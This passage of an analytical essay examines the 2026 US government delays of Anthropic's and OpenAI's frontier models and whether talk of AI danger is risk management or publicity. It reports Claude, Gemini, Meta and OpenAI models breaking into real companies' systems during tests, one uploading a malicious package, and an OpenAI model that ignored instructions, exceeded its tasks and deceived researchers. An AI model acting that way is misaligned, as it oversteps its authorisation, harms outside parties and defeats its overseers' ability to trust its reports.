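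Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology. Semafor pointed out that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join a system they had not seen. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, summarised their argument: secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing the rules. The exemption for open models weakens this argument slightly, since many of the developers left out would not have to submit anything, but it does not help small companies with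 closed models.

The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it does not seem to have done so by early December. At the end of September it added another voluntary arrangement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which six companies signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The commitment calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls. President Trump called it "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

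Within four months of its June statement, Anthropic accepted a framework that is neither statutory nor transparent. It may have thought that an unpublished procedure was better than none, as Mowshowitz had thought about the June order. A company can also accept a voluntary system without approving of its secrecy. But the companies with the most influence over the framework had already read it, so they had less reason than anyone else to press for its publication.

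### Can a company always find a fault?

No procedure is perfect, so a company can say it accepts safety delays in principle and then object to every delay it actually faces, calling one review too hasty and another too slow. It then gets credit for supporting regulation without having to accept any. When a company states its position after an order has already hurt its business, it is hard to rule this out from the statement.

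The positions the company took beforehand are better evidence, and they are mixed. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic objected to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures before companies trained the most advanced models. They warned that it could harm smaller open-source developers, according to a news report from that August reproduced by techyes. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI remained opposed. Newsom vetoed the bill.

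Both companies had also agreed that year to let the government test their models. In May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older two, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These agreements show that the companies accepted testing before release, but not that either would accept a delay because of the results.

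Anthropic went further on 10 June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a law letting the government "block or deter" dangerous deployments, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. In an accompanying essay, Amodei compared AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wrote that a model which fails high safety standards should have its release "blocked or reversed", as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Anthropic received the order two days later, so it can hardly have adopted this position in response.

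Anthropic's proposal would let the government block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". A narrow bypass that gave attackers nothing new would probably fall well short of that, so a cynic could say that Anthropic had asked for a law under which it would have won. But any standard will favour somebody in a given case, and Anthropic wrote this one before the case arose. Axios expected others to accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. The proposal only partly supports that charge. Its rules would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, so start-ups would be exempt until they grew large enough to threaten Anthropic.

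OpenAI had also published a proposal before its own delay, on the day of the president's order. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined the proposal provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology. It would require CAISI to evaluate the most advanced models before release, which is stricter than the president's voluntary system. But CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline.

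| | President's order, 2 June | OpenAI, 2 June | Anthropic, 10 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | Voluntary | Compulsory, by CAISI | Compulsory, with an independent evaluator |
| Power to block a model | Creates none, leaves existing powers alone | None for CAISI | Yes, with limits on its use |
| State AI safety laws | Not addressed | Federal law would replace them | Stay in force unless federal law is at least as strong |

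OpenAI therefore fits this view only in part. When it complained in June about the government's access process, it wanted a more predictable procedure, but it had never asked for one that could end in a refusal. Its own blueprint would have made CAISI's tests of GPT-5.6 compulsory, but would not have let officials require a limited launch. Its complaint when its own model was delayed was consistent with its earlier position, because it had not endorsed that kind of delay.

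Khan also pointed out that under OpenAI's plan, Congress could cancel the state laws at once, while the tests and definitions meant to replace them might take years to develop. The blueprint does not define "severe risk", for instance, although several of its main duties depend on the term. If Congress cancelled the state laws first, developers would for some time face fewer binding rules than they do now. OpenAI may not have intended this, but a company that mainly wanted to escape the state laws could have written much the same plan.

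Neither company has yet had a decision go against one of its models under a published process set by a law it had supported, so it is unclear how far each company's objection was about procedure. According to Duball, Trump still opposed federal legislation at the end of September, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in the technology had already made the House's earlier proposals obsolete.

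## The view that an imposed delay is ordinary risk management

A person can think the US government handled the June delays badly but was right to delay the models. Airlines wait for inspectors and drug companies wait for trial results, and few people see this as an attack on aviation or medicine. On this view, developers of powerful AI models should sometimes have to wait too, and should treat the time as part of the work. Few people at Anthropic or OpenAI said so in June. The case for the delays comes mainly from officials and outside writers, with some support from Sam Altman on the day his company's model went on sale.

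### Why officials might stop a model first

Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reports that officials worried the newest models could find software flaws, and that foreign militaries or intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, might exploit them. That worry helps explain why the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was aimed at foreigners, though a foreign agency could presumably have used an American's account.

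Even some critics of the administration accepted part of this. *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*, published in The Atlantic in June, called it "not unreasonable" for a government to want to clamp down quickly on a technology that could be so dangerous, but complained that the reasons were "hazy at best". The article also reports that officials first gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, and issued the order only when the company did not. If so, they tried something milder first, but 90 minutes is very little time to work out whether a fault is serious.

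The best argument for acting that fast is that one of the two possible mistakes is much easier to correct. Customers who lose a harmless model can have it back in weeks, whereas nobody can undo an attack on a power company. A rough sum shows how far this argument goes. Let p be the chance that a reported fault is serious, H the harm attackers would do with a serious fault, r the share of that harm a delay would prevent, and C the cost of the delay. The delay is worthwhile if

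p × r × H > C

Suppose, using invented figures, that a shutdown costs $1 billion, that attackers would do $20 billion of damage with a serious fault, and that the shutdown would prevent half of that damage. Officials should stop the model whenever they put the chance of a serious fault above 10 percent. This policy would be sensible even though many of the shutdowns would turn out to have been unnecessary. So even if Anthropic is right that the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was harmless, the officials who ordered the shutdown on 12 June could have made a reasonable decision given what they knew.

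Anthropic's better reply was that other public models could find the same software flaws. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 would have prevented almost none of the harm. If r, the share of harm prevented, were 1 percent instead of 50, the shutdown in the example would cost five times as much as it saved, even if officials were certain the fault was serious.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *concerning macrostrategic implications of fable 5 export* applied the same reasoning to the Mythos models. It said Mythos might be better at understanding large codebases, but was not "uniquely dangerous" compared with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use. It also suggested that the government might be punishing Anthropic for having warned officials about its own models. Nobody has shown that this was the motive, but if developers come to believe it, they will have a reason to withhold future warnings,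 and officials will have less information.

Officials could reply that, on the evening of 12 June, their only evidence for the comparison was Anthropic's own claim, and that a pause would give independent testers time to check it. That seems fair, although it justifies a pause of days better than one of nearly three weeks. The same argument would also have been a reason to examine GPT-5.5 closely, which stayed on sale.

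Some harms from a shutdown continue after it ends. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the order had damaged trust among AI users around the world, and that this trust would be hard to rebuild even after the reversal. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to consider open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". A move to open-weight models is a problem for the view that the order was risk management, because nobody can recall such a model once people have downloaded it. If many customers switch, officials will have less control over the next model with a dangerous fault than they had over Fable 5.

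The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, described a similar problem in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. Supporters of strict controls assume that American technology will always be the best, so they see little harm in keeping it at home. Their opponents want to sell it everywhere so that the world comes to depend on it before rivals can catch up. CSIS thought both sides were wrong and that there might be no right answer, which gives little guidance to an official who has to respond to a reported bypass.

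### What Altman said on 9 July

Of the staff at either company, Altman came closest to endorsing this view. On 9 July, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, he told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) lists Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the officials he had dealt with. Altman called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", Axios reported. He said it was good that officials tested new models and looked for problems, "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". He thought the government shared those goals and guessed that the next release would go "much smoother".

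Two weeks earlier, Altman had told his staff that OpenAI did not prefer the arrangement for the long term. His July remarks sound much warmer, but they are compatible with his position in June, when he objected to a permanent system in which officials approved customers one by one. The July remarks praised testing, with three conditions. Holmberg reports that OpenAI had also said it was working with officials on "a repeatable process for future model releases", so the company already expected some kind of review to continue.

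Judged by his own conditions, the review of GPT-5.6 was fast, taking 13 days, but it is harder to call it understandable because agencies had not yet finished the framework for such reviews.

Altman's tone may have changed for several reasons. He had by then watched government testers at work and may have been impressed. He also had to deal with the same people over his next model. And although the review had been a nuisance in June, he was launching a product in July and had good reason to mention that the government had examined it, since this could help sell it.

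OpenAI also had other business pending. In the same interview, Altman said reports that the company had offered the government a 5 percent stake contained "a lot of inaccuracies", and he answered "I don't know" when the interviewer asked about a public share offering that year. With those matters open, he had little to gain from a quarrel with the Treasury secretary. These explanations could all be true. The interview would be better evidence of a change of mind if Altman had said what the testers found.

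### What the delays changed

Anthropic's changes are better documented. Smillie reports that the talks over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led the company to add cybersecurity safeguards. The main one was the new classifier, which CAISI tested. So the delay ended with a specific, tested improvement, as a defender of imposed delays would hope.

The improvement was narrow, however, because it blocked one technique and a stranger could still find another. Anthropic could probably also have trained the classifier while customers kept using the model. Software companies routinely fix flaws in programs while still selling them, and they withdraw a program only when a flaw is very serious.

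A defender can reply that the shutdown may be the reason the fix was made. David Sacks says Amodei had already refused to make one, and if that is true, the order achieved something a request had not. Otherwise, a phone call and a week's notice might have produced the same classifier without interrupting anyone's work.

Altman did not say what OpenAI had changed. Some of the "many changes" may have loosened the safeguards, since OpenAI had meant the preview to show whether they blocked too much. Others may have concerned the launch rather than the model. Holmberg mentions a "layered safeguard stack", meaning several mechanisms that each try to stop misuse, but OpenAI had built safeguards into the model before the preview began, so the phrase does not show what the extra two weeks added.

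This gap matters because OpenAI's case could have been the most persuasive one for imposed delays. The company had strong safety staff, ample computing power for testing, and an obvious interest in launching without an accident. If government testers still found a serious hole that OpenAI had missed, it would be hard to argue that developers can be left to check their own models. Altman may have said "impressive" because the testers found such a hole, or he may have just been polite.

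### Break-ins during the companies' own tests

Over the summer several Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In June people could still argue about whether these models would do so. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four such incidents, which Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one incident Mythos 5, one of the two models the Commerce Department restricted in June, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where programmers might have downloaded it.

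Anthropic blamed the faulty set-up only partly. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behaviour misaligned, meaning at odds with what the company wants from its models. It found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. UK government testers reported a separate incident.

Other developers had the same trouble. Meta confirmed that one of its models had got into a real company's systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed the same of Gemini, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026) put the number of companies at three. OpenAI's systems breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety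 Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) places that breach in a series of disclosures about OpenAI's agents acting without authorisation.

These incidents make it much harder to say that officials feared something imaginary. A model that can get into a real company's network by mistake can presumably do so for a person who wants it to. The incidents are a reason to raise the estimate of H in the sum above, the harm that a serious fault could cause.

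The summer incidents do not show that the June measures were the right ones. The officials who acted against Fable 5 were worried about outsiders tricking a public model into helping them. In the summer incidents, the developers' own tests went wrong, and in Anthropic's cases the testers had asked for attacks, though on simulated targets. Postponing a public release does not prevent that, because the company still runs its models internally and may well run more tests than usual, each of which needs a properly sealed environment. An official who wanted to prevent these break-ins would have inspected the test set-ups.

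The incidents also lend some support to Anthropic's argument from June. Models from four developers had broken into real systems, so the ability was evidently common, and taking one company's models off the market would have left attackers with several others to try. One could reasonably conclude both that the danger was real and that the order did little to reduce it.

### David Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants

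David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, made the fullest argument by a former insider for treating slowness as normal. He explained his resignation in an essay, published in The Atlantic on 3 October, that criticised the safety system he had helped to build. He had spent three and a half years at the company and had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet ifanr adds, in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), that he led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release.

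Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, watching what goes wrong and improving the safeguards. He called it trial and error. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow in scale as the systems become more capable. His criticism challenges the lesson OpenAI had drawn from its caution over GPT-2. Learning from mistakes works well while they do little harm, but once a single mistake can mean a break-in at another company, a developer needs to find more of a system's faults before running it.

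Robinson wanted AI companies to copy industries that already work this way. Nuclear plants and airlines rely on several safeguards at once and on "careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). These measures are meant to keep "the occasional and inevitable human error" from ending in disaster (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*). "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

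If a plant has three independent barriers and each fails once in a hundred times, all three will fail together about once in a million times. If one mistake can disable all three, the figure is once in a hundred, and the extra barriers add little protection. Anthropic's incidents illustrate why independence matters. The network should have kept the models away from real systems, and the models' own judgement should have kept them from attacking real targets. But the testers had told the models that nothing around them was real, which weakened the second barrier before the first one failed.

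AI developers cannot copy a nuclear plant's methods step by step. Engineers understand in detail how a reactor can fail and can estimate how often each part will break, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Robinson could fairly reply that this weaker understanding is a reason for developers to move more slowly.

David Robinson's essay supports imposed delays only indirectly. According to Chen's headline, he called for AI to be regulated like nuclear power, but The News International reports that he blamed OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule. He wrote that his former colleagues were clever and hard-working and tried to make good choices, but that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and so fails to take enough care. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

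If he is right, governments have a stronger reason to step in, because a company that cannot slow down on its own needs someone else to slow it. But an imposed delay does not necessarily make anyone more careful. A team that has to wait two weeks for officials can use the time to review its model or to start on the next one. An order that arrives on a Friday evening and takes effect at once also bears little resemblance to time-consuming planning.

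Other staff had raised similar fears in September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay, "An Alien Mind", about what the laboratories are building. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, considered it the most candid statement from a leading laboratory that year. In the same week the Wall Street Journal reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was leaving the industry because he thought things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. Amodei had by then called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman backed him, so by the autumn the heads of both companies whose models the government had delayed were saying publicly that AI was moving too fast. Most of these warnings concerned systems that might escape human control, a different danger from the one officials named in June.

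Readers disagreed about how much weight Robinson's warning deserved. Some of those quoted by ifanr praised him for treating safety as a practical subject with an existing literature. Others thought that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. One commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, joked that Robinson had earned enough from AI to be free to criticise it. Disclosure would be useful because criticism is more credible when it comes from a former employee who still holds shares and would lose money if people believed it. But Robinson's wealth doesn't affect whether trial and error is a safe way to develop these systems.

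Current employees may find it harder to speak. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left as the company's chief futurist in July, accepted that safety researchers should not be free to reveal technical secrets, but thought OpenAI had told the public too little about what the three had supposedly done. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure.

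OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Constantin reports that a spokesperson also said the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. This response addresses the break-ins but not the complaint about sprinting between launches. OpenAI could have pointed to its decision that same week to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that its internal checks could still stop a launch.

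There had already been a dispute about who carries out those checks. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed the risk of catastrophes, and had assigned areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson listed research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to the head of safety. That is fairly close to the arrangement the newspaper had described, so the dispute may have been mainly about whether it still counts as a team.

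## The view that talk of danger is publicity

The publicity charge is that a developer talks about danger to advertise its model or keep control of it. Researchers accused OpenAI of this over GPT-2 in 2019, and OpenAI's chief executive accused Anthropic of it in April 2026. Calling a delay "risk management" assumes that someone has described the risk honestly, but the first description of an AI model's risk often comes from the company that built the model and hopes to sell it.

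### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, in the post *Project Glasswing* (2026), it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had worked out how to exploit many of them without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including some who would take less care, to reach this level soon, and it wanted the people who maintain important software to have a head start.

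Press reports often undercounted the organisations that got access. For example, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) put the number at about 40. Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and said it had also admitted more than 40 other organisations. On 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) described the first group as "roughly 50" and announced about 150 more.

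Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said it would not make the model generally available until it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would first test them on a less capable model.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* described Mythos as a model that Anthropic "says is too dangerous to release to the general public". Anthropic had not used those words in its announcement, just as OpenAI had not used them about GPT-2. The paraphrase was fairer for Mythos than for GPT-2, because Anthropic had warned of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security.

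### Altman's bomb shelter

Two weeks later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman appeared on the technology podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" and compared the company to someone who announces they have built a bomb and then offers to sell people a shelter. He conceded that some of the concern about safety was real.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, since Anthropic was giving its first partners free use of the model. But the same company had built the threat and was offering protection against it. By June, Anthropic was also selling Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests fixes.

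Put as an argument, the charge goes like this:

1. Anthropic gains customers and influence when people believe that its model is dangerous.
2. A company in that position would give the warning whether or not it was true.
3. The warning is therefore no reason to believe in the danger, and a restriction based on it mainly serves Anthropic.

The first premise is plausible. After the announcement, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned major banks about Mythos, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*, which brought the model attention that advertising could not have bought. The second premise is probably too strong, because a false warning would embarrass the company once outsiders tested the model. Even if both premises are true, they show only that people should look for better evidence than the company's word, not that the model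 is harmless.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company would issue such a warning nine times in ten if its model were dangerous and six times in ten if it were not. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should put the chance of danger at 60 percent after hearing the warning. Now suppose an outside laboratory tests the model and reports serious hacking ability, which it would do for nine in ten dangerous models and one in ten harmless ones. The chance rises to about 93 percent. The warning was weak evidence because the company had a motive to give it, but that motive doesn't make the laboratory's result any less informative.

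Altman had a commercial motive too. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent some of its investors a note about its advantage in computing power that month, after the Mythos announcement. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's warning because Anthropic sells AI should discount Altman's criticism for the same reason.

### What outside testers found

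If the danger were mostly advertising, outside testers should have found Mythos little better at attacking software than earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its results are in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and, for a newer version of the model, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index for *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026)

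| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", 32 steps | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 steps | Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps |
| The same, newer version of Mythos | Finished in 6 of 10 | GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower", an attack on industrial systems, newer version | Finished in 3 of 10 | No earlier model had finished it |
| Epoch AI's index | About 7 months ahead of the trend | GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead |

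No model had completed "The Last Ones" before Mythos. The institute cautioned that its simulated networks had no staff defending them and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers could therefore conclude that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but not that it could break into well-defended ones.

Epoch AI also distinguished finding flaws in software from writing code that exploits them, two abilities that Anthropic had mentioned together. It found a large improvement in writing exploits. Anthropic's own tests, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, also showed a large improvement. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times.

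The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI followed 21 organisations and found that their recorded serious flaws rose to 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million of free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent that much on them. The best counterexample is curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, in which Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that Mythos was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

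That maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, was already dealing with a large number of security reports before the Mythos announcement. Willison quotes him as saying that many of them were "really good" and that he spent hours on them every day. His account supports both sides, because he had seen that AI had become good at finding flaws but doubted that Mythos was special.

Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed about as capable as Mythos and that its release had caused no catastrophe. According to Epoch AI, some of the comparisons behind the capability claim used an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The lack of a catastrophe is also weak evidence, because OpenAI had put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5.

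Anthropic seems to have overestimated its lead. It predicted that a rival would need six to 18 months to release a comparable model, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that less than three months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5 percent on ExploitBench in OpenAI's tests, against 74.2 percent for Mythos Preview. Such an overestimate flatters the company that makes it. The smaller lead also weakens the case for calling Mythos uniquely dangerous, though the danger is hardly less serious if several companies can create it.

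Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype", and that wide access to them would probably force people to fix software much faster. On the first day, Willison had written that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but that he expected the caution was warranted in this case. He also looked up the OpenBSD fix and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old.

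These findings rule out the simplest version of the charge, that there was nothing to fear. Anthropic could still have exaggerated the danger, or it could have been sincere and also enjoyed the attention.

The best evidence for suspicion is the timing of Fable 5, Anthropic's public Mythos-level model. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built good enough safeguards for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It released Fable 5 a week later, which a cynic would take to mean that Anthropic cited the danger only until its product was ready. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had changed its position.

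A more innocent explanation may be that Anthropic decided to accept less precise safeguards. It had said that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, and those on Fable 5 were not very precise, since many users complained about harmless requests being blocked. Still, Anthropic must have known on 2 June how close the release was, and readers of that day's post would not have guessed.

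### OpenAI limits its own models

Altman's company had restricted a model for similar reasons a week before the podcast. On 14 April, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests, and limited it to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. On 7 May, in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to people who defend critical infrastructure.

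Altman could fairly say that the cases differed. The public could use the ordinary GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI held back only the versions that would carry out riskier requests. OpenAI described GPT-5.5-Cyber as more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not meant to be much more capable. It also planned to admit thousands of individuals through identity checks, while Anthropic had selected about 50 organisations. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

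So Altman could consistently accept that such models were dangerous and object to Anthropic's short list of partners. That complaint about access is reasonable, and he could have made it without mentioning marketing. Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach. On 6 October it announced three levels of access that security teams can apply for, with Mythos 5.1 among the models included. This makes it less likely that Anthropic had wanted to restrict the technology to chosen partners permanently, although by then it also had a competitor with a more open programme.

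In July OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models, even the cheapest, as "high" in cyber capability, the level below "critical". Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the models' risks, states that the new safeguards on Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones. OpenAI admitted that these safeguards could also get in the way of harmless users, and few companies would annoy paying customers purely for publicity.

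OpenAI treated the danger as real but drew a different conclusion from it than Anthropic had in April. It argued that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks, so giving many people access would make software safer.

OpenAI also advertised its models' hacking skills. Its updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, announced on 22 June, scored 85.6 percent on the CyberGym test, against 83.8 percent for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Epoch AI considers that test nearly saturated, meaning the best models already score close to the maximum. The 1.8-point gap therefore has little value except as a selling point. Altman's accusation of fear-based marketing could equally have been made against OpenAI.

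### Who was to blame for the restrictions?

After the government restricted models from both companies, the charge changed, and some opponents of AI regulation said that people who had warned of danger had brought the restrictions on themselves and everyone else. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of those blamed, replied on thezvi in late June and named Marc Andreessen and his a16z colleague Martin Casado among his accusers.

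Mowshowitz paraphrased these critics as arguing that the White House would not have begun approving customers one by one if people like him had not warned of a problem and called for laws, and that such people should have known how governments work. He also reported that Andreessen told him he had got what he wanted, then deleted the post. Mowshowitz disagreed with the critics and summarised their case with some sarcasm, so they might put it better themselves.

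The order of events gives the accusers some support. In April Anthropic wrote that it had been discussing Mythos with US officials, including its use in attacks, and that governments had an essential role in reducing such risks. Three weeks later the White House was opposing wider access to the model. Officials reportedly limited GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability, which suggests that Anthropic's model had become the standard for judging other companies' models.

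Mowshowitz replied that the warnings were a response to the problem, not its cause. Besides his comparison with the pandemic, he imagined telling a homeowner to take precautions against termites, then being blamed when the owner finds termites and burns the house down. He thought his accusers were more to blame than he was, because Andreessen and David Sacks had spent years insisting that nobody needed to prepare. He also quoted a commentator called Teortaxes, who conceded that Dario Amodei's statements "may have contributed on the margins" but thought anyone who had seen *Terminator* could understand why a state would seize military-grade AI.

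If Mythos had been no better at attacks than older models, the accusers would be right that Anthropic had frightened the government into a mistake. The British tests and Epoch AI's index suggest that there was something to warn about. Officials would probably have heard about it anyway, since dozens of companies were using Mythos to repair their software and GPT-5.5 was nearly as capable. Mowshowitz also thought the White House would have restricted GPT-5.6 even without the executive order of 2 June, which is plausible but impossible to check.

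His own accusation is also open to doubt. He mentions SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, among the missed chances to regulate AI better. The bill would have produced more information about models, but it would not have stopped the Commerce Department from using export controls.

In June, Anthropic lost the use of its two best models for more than two weeks, partly because officials had come to see that kind of model as a security risk. If its warnings about danger were marketing, they backfired. A company that issues a similar warning now knows that the government may act on it, which makes the warning slightly more believable than it was in April.

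### Damage beyond the rival

Altman was criticizing Anthropic, but his charge could also make people trust safety restrictions less, including OpenAI's. Someone who believes that Anthropic talks about danger because it sells has no obvious reason to believe that OpenAI limits GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted users for safety. This is an inference from the argument, not a finding about what listeners concluded. Some may have thought worse only of Anthropic, or only of Altman.

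Altman conceded that some of the concern was real, but retellings can easily leave this out. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* introduced him as someone who "remains unconvinced by Anthropic's claims", which is a stronger position than he took.

Suspicion can be useful when it leads people to check. Epoch AI gathered its evidence because sceptics had said that Anthropic was exaggerating, and the public now knows more about Mythos as a result. But most people will not read fifteen benchmarks. The AI Security Institute ended its April report by urging organisations to install security updates regularly and control who can use their systems. An office manager who has heard that the scare was a sales pitch may put off installing those updates.

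## Whether companies speak differently of delays they choose

In June, Anthropic and OpenAI both said in effect that they could accept government checks on new models, but not the way these checks were run. The delays that AI companies choose for themselves offer a way to test that claim. If staff objected only to the procedure in June, they should describe comparable chosen delays in terms of the same kinds of risk and accept them without much complaint. If they dislike any delay, chosen delays should be rare, and staff should sound reluctant when announcing them.

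Companies will mostly choose delays they can justify, so some difference in tone between chosen and imposed delays would appear even if their staff judged a government's decisions by the same standard as their own. This makes differences in tone hard to interpret, but it is less able to explain what staff leave out of their descriptions.

### Four chosen delays and what became of the models

OpenAI had planned to release an open-weight model in mid-July 2025. On 12 July Sam Altman postponed it on X, writing that the company needed to run more safety tests and that nobody could take a model's weights back once they were public. He apologised for the bad news. Aidan Clark, who led the work on the model, posted that its abilities were excellent but that OpenAI's standard was high because it could never retire this model. OpenAI released the model as gpt-oss on 5 August. It reported that it had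 trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and that even this copy did worse than o3, an existing closed model.

By contrast, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had planned an October launch and expected the model to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, it ignored instructions, went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it gave a true account of what it had done.

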